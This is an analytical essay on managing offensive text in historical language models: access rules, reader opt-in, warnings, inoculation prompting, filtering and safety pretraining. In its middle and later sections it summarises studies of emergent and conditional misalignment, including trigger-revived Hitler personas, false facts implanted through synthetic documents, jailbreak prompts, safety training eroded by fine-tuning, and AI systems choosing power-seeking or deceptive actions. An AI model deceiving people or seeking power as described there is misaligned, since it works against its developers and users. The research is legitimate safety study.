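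*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) lets developers choose how much scanning error to accept. The corpus contains 294,369 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918, and Kocur published an estimate of how badly scanning had corrupted each one, along with the rules for excluding documents and lists of those excluded. Other developers can therefore select only the cleanest scans, or look at the exclusions and disagree with them. Toxicity scores could be published for each document in the same way.

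Letting users move the threshold doesn't help when the scores are wrong. In work by Arnett and colleagues, a classifier gave the same score to biblical dietary law and a report of a throat-cutting, so no threshold could separate them. Separate scores for different kinds of offence would be more useful, ideally from more than one classifier. The publisher should also record the date of scoring, because retraining a classifier can change its scores.

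### Admitting researchers to a model

A developer can also train on everything and control who gets the model. This option matters most for historical models, which repeat the prejudices of their period because they learned from its texts.

Ranke-4B is a family of such models from the University of Zurich, with 4 billion parameters each and cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. According to a summary on daily.dev, the team plans to publicly release the training data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the model), with a "responsible access framework" for sensitive historical content. Such a framework could range from a form that users sign to a review of each research project. Access rules are hard to combine with public checkpoints, because anyone who has a checkpoint can copy and run it without permission.

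Kocur released models trained on the Polish corpus, the largest with 349 million parameters, for anyone to download, with a content statement and terms of use. Kocur argues that the risk depends strongly on how people reach the model. A researcher who downloads a checkpoint also gets its documentation, but a member of the public might receive antisemitic statements from a chatbot without having asked about Jews. Kocur therefore advises against putting the models in a public chatbot without a filter and a visible explanation of what they are.

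Other teams have also chosen open release. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) published the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM as both a base model and an instruction-following version. Open release lets other researchers check the work without a committee deciding who counts as a scholar, but the developer loses any practical way to enforce conditions.

### Settings for readers

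Readers can choose what a finished product shows them. The chat page for talkie, a historical model with 13 billion parameters, offers a simple version of this choice. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the model's training on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 and briefly warns that its output can offend. According to *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026), after the release the team added a second model that reads the conversation and flags some replies as potentially inappropriate. The page hides each flagged reply behind a button marked "Show it anyway".

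Polay and colleagues, three doctoral students who work with AI and historical records, think this is too little. In their test, the button covered a reply in favour of racial segregation, and nothing on the page explained whose view that was. They argue that an accurate warning would describe the reply as probably incomplete and, at best, a narrow perspective on the past. Antelman and the ALA might be comfortable with such a warning, since it is mostly about where the text comes from.

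The talkie team had described the usual safety training as putting a thumb on the scale. Polay and colleagues reply that the team had already influenced the model by choosing what to train on, since the corpus leaves out handwritten sources and nearly everything in other languages. The team's position is also weaker because Levine and colleagues used a modern AI, Anthropic's Claude, to judge talkie's answers during post-training, which they acknowledge made its behaviour less true to the period. A check outside the model avoids this problem because it changes what readers see first without changing the model.

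But the button treats all offensive material alike, and readers must decide whether to reveal each reply without knowing what is in it. A better setting would let people choose in advance which kinds of material to see. A historian might allow slurs in period newspapers but still hide graphic descriptions of murder. The interface could also show a short description of each hidden reply. Both features would need a classifier that can distinguish kinds of offensive material, and existing classifiers often struggle even to distinguish a hateful page from one that discusses hatred.

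### Objections to opt-in

Settings like these work only while the developer runs the model. Both versions of talkie are available under the Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*), which lets anyone use and modify them. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download the 26.6-gigabyte chat version and run it without the button. Polay and colleagues also complain that the version best suited to serious research has no guardrails.

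A developer could keep the weights private, let approved researchers use the model over the internet, and withdraw access from anyone who broke the terms. But researchers couldn't examine the model fully and would depend on the developer to keep it running. The restriction would also achieve little for a small model with a public corpus, because someone who couldn't get the weights could train their own. Kocur trained all three sizes of the Polish model for about $104. Opt-in protects people who use the developer's own product, but, like removal, it won't stop a determined person who has the weights.

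Offensive output can also reach people who never chose to see it. Polay and colleagues' article includes a screenshot of the full segregationist reply, so its readers see text that talkie's own page would hide. Quotations from library books usually come with an author and a date, but a model's imitation of an old newspaper can lose its origin as soon as someone pastes it elsewhere. Historic England recommends placing content notes at the start of articles, videos and talks, where the audience will see them. Similarly, a chatbot could add a line about the source to any text that a user copies. This would mainly help when people share text carelessly, since anyone who wanted to mislead readers could delete the line.

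A model can also produce offensive text in response to a harmless request. Kocur gave the largest Polish model 2,577 neutral openings, and about 12% of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of those and judged 3 of them prejudiced, which would put the overall rate at around 1%. That estimate rests on only three prejudiced texts, but even a rate of 1% would affect many people in a popular product. An opt-in system therefore has to check what the model writes as well as what the user asks for.

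Another worry is that most people may never change a setting, in which case whoever picks the default decides for them, much as a developer with a filter does. Research on warnings suggests that a lot depends on how a product presents the choice. When a screen covered an image and people could uncover it, most did, so a developer who offers readers a clear choice should expect many of them to look. A setting deep in a menu would probably get much less use, and it would reduce exposure partly by leaving people unaware that they have a choice. The studies concern social media and distressing images, so the proportions could be quite different for a chatbot. The argument from adult choice also doesn't cover children, who may need a stricter default that they can't switch off.

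The hardest objection to answer is that a setting can reveal only what the model can write. If a developer removed the notice about the Italians and everything like it from the corpus, a historian who switched the setting on would probably get a poor imitation. Letting readers opt in therefore requires training the model on offensive text. People who never want to see such text have to use the same model, so they bear whatever risk comes with that training without getting any of the benefit.

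A developer could train one model on the whole corpus and another without the toxic subset, but this would roughly double the cost of pretraining. Labels could let a single model serve both purposes, though they separate the two kinds of writing imperfectly. Some readers don't need a model that has learned the material. A historian who wants to read an original notice would do better with a search tool that fetches the scanned page from an archive and shows a content note first. Opt-in output is mainly useful to people who need new text, such as a historian who wants to question a model of the 1890s about immigration, or an engineer who needs thousands of examples that no archive holds.

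## Does a warning stop a model from learning what it warns about?

Someone who is told that a notice relies on an ethnic stereotype will usually discount the notice, but a language model trained on both the warning and the notice may learn only that such notices follow such warnings. The case for written warnings therefore depends on what the model writes when no warning comes first.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested this with one kind of unwanted material, code with flaws that an attacker can exploit. Enkhbayar fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, by training them further on small datasets. Each dataset mixed clean code with a different version of the flawed code. Enkhbayar then had the models write database queries, login checks and other programs that could easily contain such flaws.

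| Training material | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs that repeat the warning |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code under warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions in fiction or news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

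The model trained on code with warnings wrote insecure code almost as often as the one trained on code without them, and it copied the warning every time. Enkhbayar concludes that developers should treat examples of what not to do as if they were examples of what to do.

### The shared-feature explanation

Enkhbayar's explanation is that a model uses much the same internal activity to warn about a flaw as to produce one. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing. One feature, associated with running code, had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and less than 20 when it wrote secure code. If a model uses the same features whether or not there is a warning, training that strengthens them on text with a warning will also strengthen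 them on text without one.

This is plausible, but the measurements don't test it well. The model was writing out real insecure code in both cases, so a feature that responds to such code should be active in both. Comparing insecure code with a prose description of the flaw would have been more informative. Enkhbayar also measured the features in a different model, Gemma-2-2B.

Attempts to undo the learning by telling the model to write securely or to act as a security expert made no difference, and neither did switching off four of the suspect features while the model wrote. Fine-tuning with the features switched off brought insecure code down to zero. Telling the model that its training might be compromised had the same effect, which suggests that the fine-tuned model could still tell good code from bad.

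### What thirty outputs can show

The rates of insecure code all fit 30 outputs per condition: 25 of 30 for plain insecure code and 23 of 30 for warned code. Enkhbayar reports that the difference is not statistically significant, and Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.75. But a sample this small can't show that the two are equal. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

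$$0.067 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.833 \times 0.167}{30} + \frac{0.767 \times 0.233}{30}} \approx 0.067 \pm 0.202$$

The warning could therefore have cut the rate by as much as 27 percentage points, or raised it by as much as 14. Training on code with warnings raised the rate by 60 points compared with the untrained model, with an interval from about 40 to 80, so the warning clearly didn't stop the model from learning. The smaller effects, such as the rise from 16.7% to 33.3% after prose descriptions, could be due to chance.

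A bigger problem is that every output from the model trained on warnings contained a warning, including the seven without insecure code. Training had taught the model to write insecure code alongside warnings, so the test may have measured mostly what it writes when a warning is present. The test provides much less evidence about what the model would write if someone had stopped it from producing the warning.

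The study also has a single author, uses small models, and concerns code. Fine-tuning differs from pretraining, where a bigoted passage sits among billions of other texts, many of which contradict it.

### Disclaimers on false documents

A study of a much larger model, using ordinary prose, suggests the same. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on false facts, using 40,000 documents that presented the fact as true and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each one. The false facts ranged from plausible ones, such as a golfer's refusal to join a rival league, to egregious ones, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

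In one version, each document opened with a statement that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false claims. Both disclaimers made the model less likely to repeat the egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the other false claims. The models still learned the content even though they easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false when the researchers asked them directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

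One variation did work. The researchers put the false facts into chats that began with an instruction to pretend they were true. When tested without the instruction, the trained model no longer repeated any of the falsehoods. The same instruction helped less on documents, where it fully blocked only the egregious falsehoods.

For a model trained on plenty of modern text, the claim that Italians are idle by nature is probably closer to the egregious end, so a warning might work fairly well. A historical model's training data contains less text that contradicts the claim. An obscure slander against a small religious sect might have nothing to contradict it in either corpus.

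### Why labels could work where warnings fail

These results seem to conflict with the success of conditional training, in which labels made Korbak and colleagues' small model much less toxic. Nobody has compared the two methods directly, so the following explanation is an inference.

With labels, the developer also labels the clean text, then uses that label to ask the model for clean text. In Enkhbayar's experiment, the clean code apparently had no label, so the model couldn't be asked for it this way. A model that imitates a mix of warned and unlabeled text will sometimes produce both a warning and the kind of text it warns about.

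Prabhumoye and colleagues' labels did little to reduce toxic output when the prompt had no label, which suggests that developers would have only a weak signal if they treated the absence of a warning as a sign of clean text.

Minder and colleagues provide some support for marking both harmful and harmless text. During pretraining, they added comments to equal amounts of each. In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, commenting on only one kind gave worse results. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a simpler scheme that puts "Safe" or "Unsafe" after every segment of text and adds a signal to stop writing after each unsafe segment.

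Minder and colleagues' results are also the best evidence that written comments can do some good in pretraining. Their 3-billion-parameter model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than a plain model. But their smaller model, when trained with comments in the third person, as most warnings are written, was only about as good as a plain model at choosing answers that fit the researchers' written values. The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on post-training in the same style as the comments, which a historical base model would not get. None of these tests measured whether the model became less likely to repeat the documents it commented on.

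### Asking for the bad trait during training

Two groups working independently in 2025 found a kind of preface that does limit what a model learns. *Inoculation prompting* puts an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each training example. When the developer then uses the model without the instruction, the trait mostly disappears.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When each example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish ones came with the instruction. The model then reliably answered in French.

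They also tested *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general, for example by praising Nazis. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated this. An instruction of similar form that didn't mention any fault did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the training text less surprising. The mathematics of the loss fits this idea. Let $z$ be the raw score that the model gives to the correct next word, before it turns scores into probabilities, and $p$ the resulting probability. Then

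$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

so training pushes the score up hard when $p$ is small and hardly at all when $p$ is close to 1. Suppose that the model gives "idle" a probability of 1% after "The Italian is by nature", but 60% if an instruction has asked for a bigoted notice. The push on that word falls from 0.99 to 0.40. There is less for the model to learn, and so less that can spread to its other writing.

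The test that comes closest to offensive text is in *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a separate paper with the same main title. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a base model, on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen because they were both persuasive and toxic. With four of the five training instructions they tried, the model's later replies were less harassing than those of a model trained without an instruction and asked afterwards to be civil. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than "Write a harassing response". Asking for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API" didn't work. The models trained with a successful instruction were also slightly more persuasive.

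Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for how much of a trait the model picks up:

$$\Delta T = k\,(T^{*} - T_s)$$

Here $T^{*}$ is the level of the trait in the training data, $T_s$ is the level the model already shows when given the instruction, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to writing without the instruction. The Reddit replies had an average harassment score of 0.36. Suppose the untrained model scores 0.05 normally and 0.30 when asked to be mean, and $k$ is 1. Ordinary training would raise its normal score by 0.31, while training with the instruction would raise it by only 0.06.

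The formula predicts that the more of the trait an instruction draws out beforehand, the more it will suppress afterwards. That was broadly true, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four settings where the researchers could measure it, and 0.69 on the Reddit data.

### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model has still learned the trait, and later work shows how easily it can return. *Conditional misalignment* describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. The model then called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in a particular format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this rate to 1% or less in most runs, but putting the instruction back in the prompt raised it to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often led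 the model to call itself Hitler.

The same paper revisits a dataset that is closer to text with a warning, in which users ask for insecure code to use in teaching. After training on it, GPT-4.1 behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar classroom framing, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they produce activity inside the model similar to what the original instruction produced. This similarity in internal activity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording. The danger varies between models and datasets. In a replication with Qwen3-32B, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found only 3 misaligned answers out of 721, from a single training run.

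O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, moved the idea closer to pretraining. They invented a token and trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave only where this token appears. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with the token present. When the token was absent, the model gave bad advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting did even better on this measure, and the documents didn't reliably help models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

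Some of this leakage may be welcome in a historical model. A historian who asks for a notice in the style of a prejudiced 1890s newspaper wants the model to write that way. But a student who asks why newspapers stereotyped Italians would use many of the same words as the warning, and might get the stereotype instead of an explanation.

### What this implies for the wording of warnings

A warning should probably describe the text that follows instead of forbidding it. "Never write things like this" doesn't help the model predict a bigoted notice, so the model would have more to learn from the notice than if the warning had described it. A film-style warning that a passage may upset readers, like one that Llama wrote for Common Corpus, probably wouldn't help much either.

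The description also has to name the right fault. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on replies that praised users and agreed with them, instructions to praise the user reduced later praise but not agreement with wrong answers. Similarly, a warning about slurs might teach a model to avoid slurs but still repeat stereotypes. If the description is too broad, the model may fail to learn things it should. In another of their tests, an instruction meant to suppress playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic. A warning that describes the whole style of an 1890s newspaper could keep the model from learning how people wrote then.

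But a good description may not be enough. Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimers described the false claims in detail, which should have made the documents less surprising, and the model learned the plausible ones anyway. Their success came from telling the model to play a part. A warning on that pattern might read:

> The following is written in the voice of an 1890s newspaper that shared a common prejudice against Italian labourers.

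Whether this would work in pretraining is uncertain. At the start of pretraining, a model can't understand a preface, so the preface can't change its predictions. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens as training goes on, including on the Reddit data. A developer could hold back the passages with warnings until the model can process ordinary prose, but they would then be among the last things it learned.

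### An experiment with old newspapers

The way to settle the matter is to pretrain the same model several times on the same historical corpus, changing only the treatment of the offensive passages:

| Treatment of offensive passages | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No preface | How much prejudice the model learns by default |
| Present, but excluded from the loss | What removal would achieve |
| Neutral note giving the newspaper and date | Whether any preface helps |
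| Warning before the passage | The original proposal |
| Description of the voice before the passage | The lesson from inoculation prompting |
| Warning after the passage | Whether position matters |
| Warning before the passage, and notes on clean passages too | Whether clean text needs a marker |

Each model would continue the same openings with no preface, with the preface used in its training, and after a historian's question that shares some of the preface's words. People who know the period would judge the continuations without knowing which model wrote them. They would count prejudiced continuations and also warnings that the model produced unprompted, as Enkhbayar's did. Each model would also be asked to explain what is wrong with passages it has not seen. Repeating the tests after giving every model the same post-training would show whether any difference survives.

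Thirty outputs per condition would be far too few. If prejudice appeared in about 1% of continuations, as Kocur estimated for neutral openings in Polish, the experiment would need about 4,700 outputs per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half. About 500 would be enough with openings that mention an ethnic group, if about one in ten continuations were prejudiced, as were the texts in Kocur's sample that mentioned such a group. Each treatment also needs several training runs, because some inoculated models in *Conditional misalignment* never called themselves Hitler under a given instruction, while others did so 90% of the time.

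The experiment would take a moderate amount of computing. Sam and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens in six to seven days, using 32 H100 chips. Seven treatments with three runs each, at 100 billion tokens per run, would take about three and a half times as much computing, or three to four weeks on the same chips.

The proposal would have failed if the models trained with warnings wrote as many prejudiced continuations as the model trained without prefaces, even when the prompt contained no warning. If the prejudice fell but returned when the prompt contained the warning's words, the warning would be working as a kind of label, and a developer might prefer an actual label because it costs less. Supporters would be right if prejudice fell in all three settings and the models explained offence better than those trained with neutral notes.

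A failure in small models would not be conclusive, however. Minder and colleagues' model beat the plain model on moral dilemmas by only about 2 points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, but by 18 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The most promising treatment would therefore need a second trial at the larger size.

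## Does removing offensive text make the finished model safer?

Some researchers would leave offensive text in the corpus, even without a warning or label, because they argue that post-training can suppress only what a model can recognise. A model trained on plenty of bigotry may represent the notice about the forty Italians as an example of a familiar kind of writing, which a developer can then train it to avoid. If the training data contains hardly any bigotry, the model may produce such writing because nothing in its internal activity marks that writing as different.

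Filtering makes a base model less toxic, as Welbl and colleagues found. The dispute is about whether it also makes the model safer after post-training, when people use it, and after someone downloads that model and trains it further.

### What filtering does to recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. For some models, they took a version of C4 without the bad-words filter and removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective. For another, they used an *inverse* filter, which removed the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06). They measured how much toxic text each model wrote. They also fine-tuned the models on labelled examples and tested how well the models recognised toxicity in four test sets, including ToxiGen.

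The table shows percentage changes compared with the model trained on unfiltered text:

| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.9 removed | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
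| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model about 5% worse at recognising toxicity. The model's score fell from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the fourth round of DynaHate, a hate-speech collection designed to be hard for classifiers.

Some of this loss could come from having less text, since the strictest filter removed 39% of it and the model also got worse at questions unrelated to toxicity. But the inverse filter also removed text, and recognition of toxicity improved. That is hard to explain unless models learn something about toxicity from toxic documents. Longpre and colleagues could train each model only once, so the small differences in the middle of the table don't mean much.

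The bad-words list reduced recognition as much as the 0.5 threshold did but cut toxic output by only 26%. A filter that kept text resembling Wikipedia and books raised toxic output by 7 to 11%. Books may be part of the reason, since they scored high for both quality and toxicity. But removing the best-written text also raised toxic output, and the researchers had no full explanation.

They advise developers to teach a model to recognise offensive text first, then curb its toxic output by other means. This advice is good only if recognising offensive text helps a model avoid writing it. A model could become excellent at labelling bigotry when asked and still write the notice about the Italians.

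### Adding 4chan to the corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether the two are linked. They started from a theory about how models store concepts. A model seems to represent a concept such as toxicity as a direction in its internal activity, and it has more concepts than it has room for separate directions, so some of them overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for, say, medicine, then pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs what it writes about medicine. For a concept $i$ whose direction is the unit vector $v_i$, they measure this overlap, or entanglement, as

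$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

which is 0 if the direction is independent of all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them.

The researchers first trained tiny networks on artificial sequences, with 12 features sharing 4 dimensions. When a group of features was rare in the training data, those features were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, their entanglement fell towards the average. Filtering makes toxic text rare, so they predicted that adding toxic text would give a real model a direction for toxicity that was less entangled with other features.

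They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus text from the message board 4chan. They varied the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of five points and trained each version twice. The models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share rose. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of the 25% model were also more accurate than those for the model trained without 4chan, though only by about one percentage point on average.

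The more important test measured how toxic the models' writing was after attempts to correct it. Li and colleagues tried a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased text. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. They applied it to the 30 components that best distinguished toxic from harmless text. They also tried two standard kinds of post-training: fine-tuning on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to teach a model to favour the better one.

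The toxicity scores below come from Perspective, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean corpus | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean corpus | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean corpus | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
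| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before correction, the model that had seen 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the corrections it was less toxic. The DPO result matters most for ordinary chatbots, because DPO is a common part of post-training and the two models ended up with almost the same loss. DPO barely changed the clean model's ToxiGen score, but it cut the 4chan model's score from 49.5 to 27.5. Fine-tuning on conversations made much less difference. Weak steering of the 4chan model also did better on both tests than the labels proposed by Prabhumoye and colleagues, and at a lower loss.

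The strong steering that produced the lowest scores in the table also made the models worse at predicting text. It raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, so the model typically gave the correct next token only a little over half the probability it had given before ($e^{-0.61} \approx 0.54$). The same steering raised the clean model's loss by only 0.28.

Comparing the models at similar losses is therefore fairer than comparing them at the same steering strength. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave about the same loss as strong steering of the clean one (2.85 against 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3), so the benefit under heavy steering depends on the test. The results for weak steering and DPO are better evidence because the two tests give consistent results and the losses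 are close.

Adding more 4chan data reduced toxicity only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the corpus and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% and had started to rise by 20%. Li and colleagues say that a developer would have to find the best amount by experiment.

They also attacked the models with 200 prompts built to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, the success rate fell to 46% on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. With only 200 prompts, the gap between the two steered models could be due to chance.

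### How much this says about an ordinary corpus

Li and colleagues added a large amount of abuse to a corpus that was already fairly clean, whereas a developer filtering web text is deciding whether to remove the small amount already there. Mendu and colleagues estimate that pages promoting hatred or violence make up only about 0.3% of web corpora such as C4 and FineWeb. The smallest dose of 4chan in the experiment, 5%, lowered the ToxiGen score after DPO by about 5 points. If the benefit were proportional to the dose, keeping the 0.3% would lower the score by about 0.3 points, which is too little to notice.

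That calculation is crude, because a model may learn more from the first examples of something than from later ones, and web corpora also contain other kinds of toxic text. Still, the result is better evidence for adding concentrated abuse to a corpus than for leaving in the offensive text it already contains.

The kind of text matters too. 4chan posts are modern and mostly crude, while the notice about the Italians is neither. The improvement on ToxiGen is encouraging because nearly all of ToxiGen's statements are free of slurs. However, Perspective scored the outputs, and classifiers like it can miss politely worded bigotry. A corrected model might have scored well even if it had replaced slurs with remarks about the idle nature of Italians.

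Leaving offensive text in the training data seems to reduce general ability only slightly, if at all. Li and colleagues found that training on a moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved results on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models are highly robust to junk text and can learn useful things even from very noisy pages. This weakens the argument that a developer has to remove bad pages to get a capable model, but the paper is about text quality, so it doesn't show that bigoted text is harmless.

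### Training on safe text only

Maini and colleagues, whose experiment with tags came up earlier, provide the most direct comparison between a filtered corpus and an unfiltered one. They tried to build safety into the pretraining of SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and tested what each change to the corpus achieved.

The researchers first used language models and smaller classifiers to score web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. Llama 3.1 rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 in forms such as lectures and podcasts, keeping the facts and explaining what was sensitive or misleading. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and says why. Llama then turned these conversations into short educational articles, which the researchers call moral education. Finally, they added the tags and the output filter that relies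 on them.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which included practice at refusing harmful requests. Straight afterwards they all looked safe, and harmful requests almost never succeeded. The researchers next gave the models further training on school mathematics, which can weaken their safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after that. From the third row on, each row adds something to the row above:

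| Pretraining corpus | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added, with the output filter | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than not filtering. Maini and colleagues think that a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Their result is the best evidence that removal can backfire, but the difference was only 5 percentage points. Adding rewritten pages, refusals and moral education to the safe pages made a difference of 24 points. What developers replace harmful text with therefore seems to matter much more than whether they remove it.

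These results do not support leaving offensive text unmarked. Training on the unfiltered corpus gave worse results than training on any version with rewritten pages, and the harmful text that remained in the final version was tagged. The last improvement, from 20.0% to 8.4%, also depends on the output filter, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out. The researchers added the changes one after another, so the order may have affected how large each improvement looks.

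SafeLM did about as well as an ordinary model on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It was also more helpful with requests that sounded harmful but weren't, so it had not become safe just by refusing more requests.

### Safe text first, harder lessons later

It may still be good to begin training with only safe text. Sam and colleagues used the same materials but varied when the rewritten pages, refusals and tags entered pretraining. Until then, each model saw only safe text. With the tag-based output filter described earlier, introducing them from the start worked best. Under ordinary text generation, however, the safest base models saw only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training and then got everything else. The least safe base model saw only safe text throughout.

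An intermediate start still had an advantage after post-training. After further training on mathematics, a start at 20% gave the best results. Sam and colleagues guess that learning language and general facts first gives a model a firmer basis for learning about harm, but their experiment didn't test this directly.

The poor result for safe text is also weaker evidence against filtering than it seems. The model trained only on safe text saw no rewritten pages or refusals during pretraining, while all the others saw both. It may have done badly because it lacked the harmful subject matter, or because it lacked hundreds of examples of how to decline a request. Only comparing the first two rows of Maini and colleagues' table separates these explanations, and the gap between those rows was small.

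The model trained only on safe text also did worse on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. It got 6.0% of the questions right, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on all the materials from the start. This could be because rewritten pages keep facts that a filter would delete. Sam and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the rewritten text, which is also plausible, since a clear lecture is easier to learn from than a badly written web page.

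### A test with larger models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison, focused on how AI systems behave, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. The web contains many stories about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off, and a model learning to act as an AI assistant might imitate those machines. The researchers gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was *misaligned*, meaning that the AI seeks power, deceives people or otherwise works against its developers' intentions.

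The base model trained on an ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 45% of the time in the main set of scenarios. Filtering out most discussion of AI, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, reduced this to 31%. Adding machine-written stories of AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the text, to the unfiltered corpus reduced it to 9%. Doing both worked about as well as adding the stories alone.

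Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra stories about AI systems behaving badly, which raised its rate of choosing misaligned actions to 51%. But after post-training, it chose them less often than the ordinary model given the same post-training. They connect this with Li and colleagues' finding that exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to correct. The effect isn't reliable, because some of Tice and colleagues' other ways of adding bad stories left the model worse even after post-training.

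These results apply only loosely to offensive text. The models chose between two written options rather than writing a paragraph, and the good stories closely resembled the test scenarios, though they helped nearly as much on scenarios from sources the stories did not cover. Still, as with SafeLM, good examples did more than deleting bad ones. For the notice about the Italians, the equivalent would be to add text that discusses immigrants fairly or explains the stereotype, whether or not the developer removes the notice.

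### Where removal works well

Supporters of filtering can point to much stronger results with a different kind of material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to dangerous biology from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The filter flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list of suspicious words. In one version, a classifier then checked some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

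Filtering left the models with little knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated knowledge. Safeguards added after training did about as well at first. But when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training, the filtered models resisted through about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as the best of the other safeguards. Supporters of removal hope for this advantage in open-weight models.

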